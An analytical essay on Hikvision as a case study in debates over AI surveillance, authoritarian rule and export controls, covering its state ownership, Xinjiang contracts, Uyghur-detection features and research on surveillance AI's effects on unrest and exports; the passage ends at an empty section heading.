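# Hikvision as a case study in debates on AI, authoritarian rule and export controls

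## What is Hikvision, and why do writers on AI and state power use it as an example?

Hikvision (Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co.) is a Chinese company that makes surveillance cameras and software that analyses their images. It is the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* (2026), and it sells in more than 150 countries. It became known outside its industry because it built surveillance systems for the police in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In October 2019 the United States put Hikvision on an export blacklist over the repression of Uyghurs, and writers on AI have used it as an example since.

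### Ownership and size

A state research institute set up Hikvision in 2001. *Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2023), a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, identifies the institute as the No. 52 Research Institute. (East Turkistan is many Uyghurs' name for Xinjiang.) The institute belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned group with roots in military laboratories.

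CETC still controls the company. *Hikvision, Corporate Governance, and the Risks of Chinese Technology*, a blog post from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the state's holding at 41.88%. The share had hardly changed by the end of 2025. Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists three CETC shareholders that act in concert and together held 41.96%: CETHIK Group with 37.28%, CETC Investment Holdings with 2.71% and the No. 52 institute with 1.97%.

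That is less than half, but the next largest shareholder, the investor Gong Hongjia, has only 10.50%, and Hikvision itself names CETC as its "actual controller". CSIS found that Chen Zongnian was chairman of Hikvision, head of the No. 52 institute and Communist Party secretary of CETHIK at the same time. Hikvision has also warned investors in its filings that the government could "exert significant influence over our business", as Healy (2021) noted in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*. Healy works for IPVM, a US trade publication on the surveillance industry, and wrote the report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. This is all good evidence that the state can direct the company, but not that officials are behind any particular sale.

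Hikvision's revenue in 2025 was 92.5 billion yuan, or $12.95 billion at the exchange rate that Hikvision (2026) used in its results announcement. Revenue was level with 2024, but net profit rose 18.5% to 14.2 billion yuan. The company spent 11.8 billion yuan on research and development. Morningstar's investor profile, *Hangzhou Hik-Vision Digital Technology Co Ltd*, lists 59,689 employees. Much of the business has little to do with policing. Hikvision also sells traffic signals, laboratory instruments and systems that monitor rivers for illegal fishing, so its total revenue is a poor measure of how much it earns from repression.

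### How a camera network becomes an AI system

A camera on its own only records, so someone has to watch the footage. Facial-recognition AI automates most of this work by matching faces to stored identities or sorting them by traits such as age or ethnicity. A typical police system works in four steps.

1. **Capture.** A camera films a street, a checkpoint or a doorway.
2. **Detection.** Software finds the parts of the picture that contain a face, a person or a vehicle.
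3. **Matching.** A neural network turns each face into a long list of numbers, so that two photographs of one person yield similar lists. The software compares the new list with those of people on a watchlist and reports a match when the similarity passes a set threshold.
4. **Alert.** The system sends the match, with time and place, to a police officer.

A low match threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more people who aren't on the watchlist. If the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000 to someone on the list, a network that scans a million faces a day will produce 100 false alerts a day, and the police must decide what to do with each.

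Hikvision describes a similar chain in one of its workplace-safety products. A wide-angle lens spots a target, a second camera zooms in and photographs the suspected violation, and a back-end system reviews the images and filters out false alarms. Some of Hikvision's cameras now run large AI models themselves, and one line of its storage devices lets an operator search billions of video records within seconds by typing a description.

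Video analysis can run in the camera, on a server or in a data centre. Wherever it runs, its function is separate from the camera's and from that of the police database that supplies the names. The same camera can be used to monitor a car park or to provide footage for checking against a watchlist.

In Xinjiang the database is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data about residents and flags people whom officials might consider a threat. Press and human rights reports name CETC, Hikvision's parent, as an architect of the platform. Healy wrote that Hikvision "is not known" to have worked with CETC on the design, though its cameras are an important source of data. The platform is less automatic than the word "AI" suggests. New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of "Re-education" Technologies in Northwest China*, which draws on interviews with former detainees,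 found that officials enter much of the data by hand or collect it by scanning people's phones. It also cites the scholar James Leibold's view that the systems probably do less than their sellers advertise, but argues that people who pass cameras and checkpoints all day change their behavior anyway.

### The Xinjiang projects

OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, found patterns of torture or other ill-treatment in Xinjiang's "vocational" detention centres between 2017 and 2019. It concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity", as quoted in CSW's *UN alleges China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang* (2022). It was more cautious about surveillance, describing allegations of a region-wide system of cameras, facial recognition and iris scans, apparently developed "in partnership with private security and technology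 companies", which it did not name in that statement. It judged the surveillance "highly invasive" and "likely to be discriminatory", as IPVM's *Hikvision Pelco Cameras Pictured in CBS Feature on Xinjiang* noted. China rejected the whole assessment as a distortion of its laws and policies (WorldECR, 2022).

The UN findings establish what the surveillance was for, and the evidence of Hikvision's part in it comes mostly from contracts. In *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, a 2022 IPVM white paper, Healy identified five projects that the company took on for Xinjiang public security authorities in 2017, worth a total of 1.86 billion yuan (about $275 million).

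| Project | Value | What it included | Hikvision to operate until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pishan County | $53 million | Regional facial recognition; camp surveillance; mosque cameras | 2040 |
| Moyu County | $46 million | About 35,000 cameras; facial recognition at all 967 mosques; camp surveillance | 2035 |
| Yutian County | $58 million | "Safe city" policing system; mosque surveillance | 2034 |
| Urumqi High-tech Zone | $73 million | About 30,000 cameras; police checkpoints; drones | 2028 |
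| Lop County | $55 million | Regional surveillance; video analysis centre | No date given |

The last column matters most. Under these contracts, Hikvision agreed to design, build, finance and operate the systems, and to hand them over only at the end of the term. Its own financial filings list the projects. Because it agreed to run cameras at 967 named mosques, Hikvision can much less plausibly claim not to know where its cameras end up than a company that sells them to a wholesaler.

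Other evidence is weaker. BBC footage from 2019 and a travel blogger's video from 2021 show Hikvision cameras at detention sites, but not who installed them or what software they ran. A former detainee, Ovalbek Turdakun, said guards watched his cell around the clock through Hikvision cameras and gave orders over a loudspeaker. This is one man's testimony, though people held in other camps gave New Lines Institute similar accounts of cell cameras.

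Healy also suspects that Hikvision's role went far beyond the five projects, but concedes that nobody can prove it without the missing tender documents. The best clue is a tender from the Aksu region, in which officials wrote that "most of" Xinjiang's county and city security command centres used Hikvision's platform. Those officials were justifying a purchase without competitive bidding, so they had a reason to stress how common the platform was.

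Another dispute concerns a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute". IPVM found job advertisements for it at a People's Armed Police base in Urumqi, open only to Han Chinese, China's ethnic majority. Some of the work involved labelling images and video, which is how engineers prepare training data for recognition software. Hikvision deleted the advertisements, denied that the institute existed and said the jobs were to serve commercial customers. In 2021 Healy said it was unclear which projects the labelling was for, and that still seems right.

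Nearly all of this evidence came through one publication, IPVM, which is openly hostile to Hikvision. Setiwaldi and CSIS both draw on it, so a long list of articles on the company can rest on few independent investigations. The contract evidence does not depend on trusting IPVM, because IPVM linked to the original documents.

### Software that picks out Uyghurs

Ethnicity detection differs from face recognition, which links a face to a name. An ethnicity classifier assigns a face to a group and needs no watchlist. According to Healy, developers have to build it separately, using thousands of Uyghur faces sorted by hand.

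At a Chinese conference in 2018, Hikvision demonstrated a feature that labelled people as an "ethnic minority". IPVM (2019) found that the company's Chinese website listed a camera that could sort people by ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", with a promised accuracy of at least 90%. The page had been up for about seven months, and Hikvision deleted it after IPVM asked about it.

The company later told the Danish newspaper *Politiken* that it had removed the function through a firmware update and that the function had not focused on any single ethnic group. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* pointed out that the company offered no proof and that the deleted page had named Uyghurs. The feature also appeared in later documents. Setiwaldi cites a December 2022 contract for a security project in Hainan, in the far south of China, with video analysis that identified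 "ethnic minorities" and Uyghurs. In October 2023, Rollet and Kashga reported in *China* that a live Hikvision guide for programmers included an "ethnic minority" option, which the company again deleted when asked about it.

The company's own product pages and contracts prove that it offered the feature, including after it claimed to have stopped. They don't show how often police used it or how well it worked. Even the advertised accuracy would give poor results in most of China. Suppose one passer-by in 1,000 in a city is Uyghur, and the software is right 90% of the time about everyone. Out of 100,000 people, it would correctly flag 90 Uyghurs and wrongly flag 9,990 others. More than 99% of its alerts would be wrong, though that may not bother a police force that wants to stop and question people on little evidence.

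Healy documented Uyghur detection in products, tests or patents from companies other than Hikvision, including Dahua, Huawei, Megvii, Alibaba and SenseTime, and found that police far from Xinjiang routinely asked for it in tenders. He considers the technology a result of state policy because national surveillance standards list ethnicity among the traits that software should recognise. But IPVM reported that Hikvision co-wrote three of those standards, so it was not simply following orders.

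### Hikvision's denials and its exit

Hikvision denies taking part in human rights abuses. It has said that it did not know where its products went or how customers used them. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* contrasts that claim with the five police projects. The company also commissioned a review of its Xinjiang contracts from Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US official. In a leaked recording that Setiwaldi quotes, Prosper told the company "We don't think you were responsible", but added that it had missed warning signs. Some contracts mentioned Uyghurs and mosques, so they appeared to target whole groups instead of criminal suspects. Prosper's account is a more useful defence than the blanket denial because it separates intent from negligence and concedes what was in the contracts.

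In December 2024, Hikvision announced in a stock exchange filing that five subsidiaries had ended their contracts with local governments in Xinjiang (Reuters, 2024). The United States had blacklisted the same five the year before. The names Wang lists in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* match the five places in the table above.

Hikvision ended five surveillance contracts in Xinjiang, but only after the projects had entered a long maintenance phase, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang*. The article speculates that the company wanted to head off new sanctions under the incoming Trump administration. Ending the contracts does not by itself remove the cameras, and local authorities could run the systems themselves or hire another firm.

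### Three arguments that use the company

The first argument is that AI strengthens authoritarian rule. It concerns AI-enabled authoritarianism, a government's use of AI to keep power by monitoring, predicting and suppressing opposition. Hikvision is a useful example because the state controls the company and its police contracts are on record. But the contracts are evidence only of monitoring. Prediction was done by a separate system, the IJOP, and no contract can show whether monitoring or prediction helps a government keep power.

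Other writers use Hikvision to present AI competition as a contest between democracies and autocracies. It suits their argument because its controlling shareholder is in Beijing and its customers are all over the world, many of them public bodies in democracies.

The third argument is about whether blacklists work as a way of governing AI. Hikvision is a natural test because the United States blacklisted it on human rights grounds and because the company had relied on American components that a blacklist could in principle cut off. Yet the Hainan system of December 2022, sold three years after the listing, ran on chips from the US firm Nvidia.

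## Does the kind of AI that Hikvision sells strengthen authoritarian rule?

The kind of AI that Hikvision sells probably strengthens authoritarian rule, but by less than talk of an all-seeing state suggests. The best evidence covers China's facial-recognition industry as a whole and applies only partly to Hikvision. Most of it comes from four economists, who argue in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) that AI and autocracy strengthen each other. Unrest leads police to buy facial-recognition AI, the AI dampens later unrest, and the contracts help suppliers develop new products that the police can then buy.

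### Unrest leads police to buy AI

The study's 9,267 episodes of unrest, from 2014 to 2020, come from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world. Its 2,997,105 government contracts, from 2013 to 2019, come from China's finance ministry. Beraja and colleagues matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies, won by only 1,095 of the firms.

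Both measures are broad. Protests make up only about a quarter of the unrest. The rest consists of demands, such as for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. The security contracts include some from "smart city" offices, which also do work other than policing.

The study compared prefectures, the level of government between a province and a county, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how far values spread around their average), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. One standard deviation of unrest was 18.5 events, while the average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, so the estimate describes the response to a major outbreak, not a small protest. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. They also bought more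 high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people and put a larger share of their recruits in desk jobs.

These purchases suggest that officials believe AI works, or at least that it is safe to buy. Mazzocco (2022) points out in *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, a CSIS article on this research, that local governments do most of the buying. Their officials' careers depend on preventing unrest, and an agency that does not spend its whole budget may get a smaller one next time. These incentives could lead officials to buy AI whether or not it works, so its effectiveness has to be tested separately.

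### Police AI dampens later unrest

Police buy AI software where they already expect unrest, so simply comparing cities that have a lot of it with cities that have little would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects the likelihood of unrest and which police can't control. A storm can cause hardship and anger at a poor official response, and it affects how easily protesters and police can get onto the streets.

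The researchers started with 18 weather measurements and used a statistical procedure called LASSO to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford brief on an earlier version of the study, gives "good weather" as an example of what favours protest, but the strongest predictors involved thunder, visibility and rain, mostly in combination with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. Weather alone predicted little. In effect, they looked at days when people were already protesting somewhere in China, and used local weather as the chance factor that made unrest spread to one city and not another.

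The core of their model is a short equation:

unrest = *a* × (AI stock) + *b* × (weather) + *c* × (weather × AI stock) + controls

"AI stock" is all the AI a prefecture's police had bought up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest predicted from the weather. The controls remove fixed differences between prefectures and nationwide changes over time. Because all the variables are in standard deviations, *b* is the effect of unrest-prone weather in a prefecture with an average AI stock, and *c* is the change in that effect when the stock is one standard deviation larger. If AI suppresses unrest, *c* should be negative.

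The estimate of *b* was 0.92 and that of *c* was −0.23, so one standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. Replacing the AI stock with a joint measure of AI and cameras gave a reduction of more than half.

| What the government had bought | Effect of weather on unrest, average stock | Effect with a stock one standard deviation larger | Change |
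|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.92 | 0.69 | −25% |
| Police AI and cameras together | 0.91 | 0.34 | −62% |
| AI for bodies other than the police | 0.94 | 0.89 | −5%, not statistically significant |

Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, as one would expect of footage that no software analyses.

The 25% figure is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The figure also covers only unrest triggered by the weather, so it can't be used to work out how many protests AI has prevented in total. Even in places with a larger AI stock, three-quarters of the weather's effect remained.

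Another problem is that, unlike the weather, a city's stock of police AI is not random. Cities that bought a lot of it may differ in other ways that make them better at stopping protests. The authors tested several such explanations. AI bought for hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies had no clear effect, so a general enthusiasm for technology does not explain the result. Past unrest and the career incentives of local leaders do not explain it either, and controlling for police hiring barely changed the estimate. But none of these checks covers informants. A police force that bought AI after a protest may well have recruited more informants too, and the estimated effect of the AI would then include theirs.

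Censorship could also distort the result if cities with more AI are better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which censors consider sensitive to different degrees. This makes censorship a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out that some cities suppress news of all three. Overall, the tests make it likely that police AI reduces unrest, but the size of the reduction is still uncertain.

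### What suppliers gain from police contracts

To measure how the contracts affected suppliers, the study followed firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers. Before the contract, the firms' software output had followed a similar trend to that of other firms.

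Any government contract might help a young company, so the paper also compares these firms with others that won contracts from civilian bodies in equally restive places. The police suppliers were again ahead by about 10 products. The gap shrank to four, and was no longer statistically significant, after controlling for the size of the firm and the value of the contract. The paper argues that this control is too strict, because money is one of the ways a contract helps. A version based on unrest predicted from the weather also gave a gap of about four, which was statistically significant. Police contracts therefore seem to help more than others, but part of the reason may be that they go to bigger firms or pay more.

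A count of software releases says little about quality, and the authors accept that most of the products were small advances. Their finding on exports rests on even less. They report that a police contract tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting, a rise of 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. But they found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 firms, and just 1% of the firms with these contracts had exported anything. (The same team studied the trade itself in Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*.)

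Police work most likely helps a company sell software to shops by giving it access to data. Facial-recognition software has to learn from huge numbers of faces filmed from different angles, and Chinese police have more such video than any private firm. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested this by splitting police contracts into "data-rich" and "data-scarce" ones, according to whether the prefecture had more or fewer high-resolution cameras than the median. Firms with data-rich contracts went on to release about two more commercial products over three years than firms with data-scarce ones. Both groups worked for the police, so the prestige of a police contract can't easily explain the difference.

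In the economists' model, police work could either help or hurt a company's commercial work. Police data helps because the company can use the same trained algorithm for both kinds of customer, but police work also ties up engineers who could have been building commercial products. The estimate implies that the help outweighed the harm. Companies seem to have known this, since Mazzocco notes that data-rich contracts attracted more and lower bids. Mazzocco also cautions that in some areas of AI, data may now matter less than computing power.

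### How well the findings fit Hikvision

Beraja and colleagues name Hikvision in a footnote as an example of a hardware company that puts substantial resources into AI software. They make no separate estimate for Hikvision, and their average over more than a thousand police suppliers may not hold for Hikvision, the largest of them.

The finding on unrest fits Hikvision fairly well, because the company sells both cameras and recognition software, the combination with the larger effect. The finding on innovation fits much less well, because it is based on firms' first police contracts. Such a contract can transform a start-up, but Hikvision had the state's backing from the beginning. The data advantage would apply only if Hikvision trained its products on police footage. The Urumqi advertisements for image-labelling jobs are some evidence that it did, but not proof.

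The study's evidence is mainly about ordinary Chinese cities, where police worry about sporadic protests. It is least informative about Xinjiang, where Hikvision's record is worst. Its main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of Xinjiang's police AI contracts. Counts of reported unrest are also a poor measure of control there, because the authorities detained large numbers of people who had not protested. The study's results on innovation, however, held when Xinjiang was excluded from that analysis.

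The paper's contract data are also getting old. They end in 2019, the year the United States blacklisted Hikvision and well before language models reached police cameras. The paper explicitly denies that China's stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)" and claims only that AI contributes to the state's power to coerce.

### Informants and police organisation

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks that even this can distract from what matters most, the people and organisation on which China's surveillance rests. Pei makes this argument in *The Sentinel State* (2024), a book based largely on local government yearbooks, and in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). Party committees at every level coordinate the work and divide it among police, universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies. Pei roughly estimates that 0.7%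 to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, serve as general informants, mostly unpaid. A further 7.3 to 12.7 million are on the two main watchlists. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target.

Pei thinks technology helps but has many blind spots. It mostly records what people do in public, and they can evade it by wearing a mask or leaving their phone at home. Someone still has to knock on the door to check where a person on the watchlist is. History supports Pei on this point, since Chinese police, as Mazzocco notes, were already good at tracking dissidents before they had AI.

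Other writers treat technology as central. Liyanage (2025) describes Chinese AI as part of a quest for "precision authoritarianism", meaning finely targeted social control that China can export. But ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), which analysed some 76,000 procurement notices, found that coordination between China's surveillance systems was "partial at best" and their efficacy uncertain.

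Newer procurement records show how closely the two approaches are linked. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study in which the research group C4ADS examined 346,298 records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Terms in the records refer to an alarm for the "Identification of Non-Han Persons", but also to a "Become a Family Campaign" and a border patrol team. One slogan calls for surveillance with "No Cracks, No Blind Spots, No Gaps", which is a goal rather than a description of existing surveillance.

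Pei and the economists disagree less than it seems. Pei asks what the system depends on, while the economists study what happens when police add AI to it. AI could cut weather-driven unrest by a quarter even if informants do most of the surveillance. The two accounts are in tension over staffing, because police forces that bought AI later hired fewer people, which suggests that software can replace some of the labour Pei considers essential. But the drop in hiring was among police officers, mainly those on patrol, and not neighbourhood informants.

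Pei can estimate how many informants there are but not how much unrest they prevent. The economists measure unrest, but they have no data on what police did with the software. Pei's complaint that researchers know what hardware China has bought but very little about how the systems work therefore applies to their study too.

### Language models in police cameras

The technology has changed since both sides gathered their evidence. Olcott (2026) drew on interviews and more than a dozen procurement documents for the *Financial Times* report *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*. The report found that local police across China were adding language models and behaviour analysis to their camera networks. In 2024, after a series of violent attacks in public places, the minister of public security had told them to upgrade and move towards predictive policing.

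Hikvision is one of the main suppliers. According to its *Guanlan AI Applications* (2026), it launched its large AI models for video more than a year before September 2026. Police can use its text search to look for "a woman wearing a red hat", for example, whereas the previous system could search automatically only if they already had a picture. A police tender from Datong, a city in northern China, lists Hikvision cameras that identify a person's gender, posture and clothing. Hikvision's name may not appear among the winners of such contracts because its distributors bid for them instead. Hikvision told Olcott that its products record "the objective, real world" and make routine work more efficient.

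This kind of search weakens one of Pei's points. Police can search for a red hat or a way of standing, so they can look for someone who is wearing a mask or whose face they have never recorded. It also removes much of the labour of watching video. An industry executive said of the police in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city, "It saves a lot of time".

Predicting behaviour is harder than detecting it. Pei told Olcott that the old system was reactive and bad at working out the intentions of people not already under watch. The new cameras can send alerts when crowds gather or someone lingers by a bridge, but they are still detecting visible behaviour. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes far more ambitious claims at a Beijing police expo, where companies promoted cameras that they said measure suspects' vital signs and even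 their "core motivation". There is good reason to doubt such claims. Covering a similar event in *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, the New York Times found it hard to tell how many of the systems worked and how many were hype to win contracts.

Better software would not remove what Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, calls the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". The trade-off is the same as with a face-matching threshold, but the consequences are political. A low threshold flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a University of Georgia summary of the research, gives the example of China's zero-COVID policy, under which monitoring systems flagged huge numbers of people as potential risks and unrest followed.

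The dilemma is real, but it constrains a government only if the people it wrongly flags can make trouble for it. The COVID controls affected most of the population, whereas in Xinjiang the authorities treated a minority as suspect and were evidently willing to accept a great many false alarms.

Officials also still have to act on what the software finds. Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network in November 2026, with national security among its stated purposes. They told the state-run *Global Times* that officers would review everything the system flagged (Zhao 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). This is the police's own account, but it describes a system that still needs officers and makes them more productive, much as the economists' hiring data suggest.

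For now, money limits the upgrade of China's camera network. Analysts put the cost of the network's first generation at 300 billion yuan (about $44 billion). Olcott gives budgets for 12 tenders, which range from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district, and new AI cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones. Some police forces therefore keep their cameras and replace only the local servers that process the video.

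Pei warned in 2024 that local governments, which pay for about 85% of domestic security, might struggle to maintain the surveillance systems they had built. Some have since paid late for existing surveillance contracts, or not at all. One person with direct knowledge told Olcott that payment problems triggered Hikvision's withdrawal from its five Xinjiang contracts. Biometric Update had suggested instead that the company feared new sanctions.

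## Does Hikvision show that AI competition is a contest between democracies and autocracies?

Hikvision's history supports only part of the claim that AI competition is a contest between democracies and autocracies. It shows that demand from police in an authoritarian state can help build a world-leading company, whose products then spread abroad. It doesn't show that these exports make other countries more authoritarian, or that democracies could prevent this by developing better AI models.

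### The case for seeing a contest

Some argue that democracies must stay ahead in AI because Chinese police pay companies to develop surveillance AI, the companies sell it abroad, and foreign rulers use it to stay in power. The Washington think tank CNAS wrote in 2021 that many Chinese technology companies "perfect their products in the domestic market" by helping the party-state with repression, then look for buyers in authoritarian states and fragile democracies.

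That year a US government commission on AI and national security, the NSCAI, gave the argument official backing. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, its leaders, Schmidt and Work, wrote that "The AI competition is also a values competition" and called China's use of AI at home a "chilling precedent". In its chapter on international technology policy, the commission accused China of using digital development to "export authoritarianism". The letter is about Chinese surveillance in general and does not name Hikvision.

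AI companies now apply the argument to much more powerful systems. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published that May, argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limited their reach, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. It cites facial recognition in Xinjiang as evidence, though it never mentions Hikvision, and adds that China's exports have already helped autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most capable AI models by 2028. The company competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would gain from the limits it recommends placing on them.

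Peterson and Hoffman (2022) do name Hikvision in their policy brief, *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption*. They argue that Chinese exports stand out because of China's political system, in which companies design their products around the party-state's needs and face few ethical obstacles.

Hikvision has built at least one product that fits this description closely. At a 2022 CSIS event with Mazzocco, the New York Times journalist Paul Mozur described a Hikvision system for tracking petitioners, people who travel to Beijing to complain about local officials. It records how each petitioner reached Beijing, their mental state and what had recently happened to them. The aim is to collect enough data to train an algorithm to predict who will petition next. This goes beyond the monitoring in Hikvision's Xinjiang contracts, and a democratic government would have little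 lawful use for it. But the system Mozur described was for Chinese officials, not for export.

### Who buys surveillance AI from China

The best evidence on exports comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, in which Beraja and colleagues counted international sales of facial-recognition AI from 2008 to 2021. They started with 1,300 references in a 2019 report on AI surveillance from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year from each source, and research assistants checked the results, which left 313 confirmed deals. The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report, which raised the total to 1,377. Because a report on surveillance states might cover an unusual set of companies, they also searched for deals by other firms on a commercial list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies.

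They ended up with 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, or 15% of the total, and the United States came second with 215. In 2022, when the work was still in progress, one of the economists, David Yang, told the CSIS event that China accounted for half of the world's deals.

Splitting the buyers by type of government shows the political tilt. The table covers the 100 largest economies. "Strong democracies" are those that score at least 7 on Polity, which rates political regimes from −10 to 10.

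| Average number of import deals per country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 (9%) | 2.2 (26%) |
| From the United States | 2.4 (13%) | 0.8 (9%) |
| From elsewhere | 14.2 (78%) | 5.5 (65%) |

China's share of the surveillance AI deals is almost three times as high among weak democracies and autocracies as among strong democracies. Yet governments and companies in the weak democracies and autocracies still made about three-quarters of their deals with suppliers from countries other than China. Strong democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI overall as the other group, partly because they are richer and a few very heavy buyers pull up their average.

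The economists compared China's exports of surveillance AI with its other advanced exports, such as laser equipment, to check whether China simply sells more of everything to undemocratic countries. They adjusted for the size of each importing economy and its distance from China. Only surveillance AI exports skewed toward autocracies and weak democracies. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to one of these countries than to a strong democracy, beyond any such difference in its other exports. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 42 points, so the direction of the skew is much more certain than its size. US exports showed no such skew.

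Chinese foreign aid did not explain the result, and American restraint mostly did not either. Google, IBM and Microsoft have restricted sales of this kind, but none did so before 2018. In earlier deals, China's tilt was still 17 points, though this smaller estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The figures are a rough guide to Hikvision's exports. They count deals rather than cameras, and the economists know the value of only about 5% of the deals. The main text never mentions Hikvision, and its example of a Chinese sale is a Huawei policing system in Laos. The data also come from public sources such as company announcements. Hikvision sells many ordinary cameras through distributors, and small purchases by shops or town councils are unlikely to be announced. The study probably misses much of this trade, which may be split differently between democracies and autocracies.

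### Unrest, imports and democratic decline

Weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. When a country's unrest was one standard deviation higher, the likelihood of a Chinese deal that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on the controls. Beraja and colleagues found no rise before the unrest and no significant change in the two years after it. Strong democracies did not react to unrest this way, and purchases from the United States did not follow the pattern. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, but Chinese investment in construction and infrastructure did not. These governments apparently wanted tools of control, not just more business with China.

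Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw a larger fall in an index of how free, fair and peaceful their elections were. The timing fits two explanations equally well. The technology may have caused the decline, or rulers frightened by protests may have ordered cameras, imported weapons and harassed the opposition at the same time. In the second case, the elections would have got worse even without the cameras.

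The economists prefer this second explanation, and describe the imports and the decline as possible "joint outcomes" of a move towards tighter control. In their study of Chinese police, they could use the weather as a source of random variation, but here they have nothing random that led one government to buy surveillance AI and a similar government not to.

The results for American technology are another reason for doubt. Elections also deteriorated in weak democracies and autocracies that bought surveillance AI from the United States during unrest. The estimated fall was slightly larger than for Chinese technology (0.67 points on the index against 0.56), though much less precise. If Chinese products were spreading China's political model, American products should not show the same pattern.

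There is some evidence that the technology helps undemocratic governments survive. Only one of the 21 countries with high imports from China during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 with low imports. But a difference of four countries could easily be due to chance.

### Why governments buy

Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, found that countries have their own reasons for buying Chinese surveillance platforms, whereas talk of China "exporting authoritarianism" treats Beijing as the initiator. Countries that matter strategically to China are more likely to adopt the platforms, but so are countries with high crime rates. By late 2019, Greitens had counted more than 80 countries that used them for policing and public safety, according to Asia Policy Program's *Sheena Greitens Contributes to Wilson Center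 Report on The Rise of China* (2021). That many countries are very unlikely to be a bloc of China's political allies.

Price matters too. At the event with Mazzocco, Mozur said he had seen China export plain cameras more often than facial recognition. He thought the main global effect of Chinese companies so far had been to make surveillance cameras extremely cheap. That description fits a mass manufacturer like Hikvision, and a city with a robbery problem needs no ideological reason to buy cheap cameras.

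The usual reply is that local demand and Chinese strategy work together. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem The Global Spread Of Its Tools* (2022) accepts that buyers have local aims, but argues that Beijing's promotion of its technology shapes what they choose. Peterson and Hoffman report that Chinese companies created a market in Latin America by supplying equipment at a discount or for free. Chinese companies were also the only ones to propose facial-recognition standards at the UN's telecommunications agency, and many countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East adopted them. The standards are better evidence of Chinese influence than the sales, because a standard can shape what governments buy from every supplier. Discounts are weaker evidence, since companies everywhere use them to win customers. Beraja and colleagues say their data can't show whether the Chinese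 state subsidises sales to autocracies.

A government that buys surveillance equipment to fight crime can still use it for political purposes later. In Ecuador, where Chinese companies built the national emergency and public security system, Mozur described a camera placed outside a dissident's home. Greitens's findings are therefore good evidence against the idea that Beijing directs the trade, but they don't resolve concerns about how governments use the equipment.

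### Democracies as customers and suppliers

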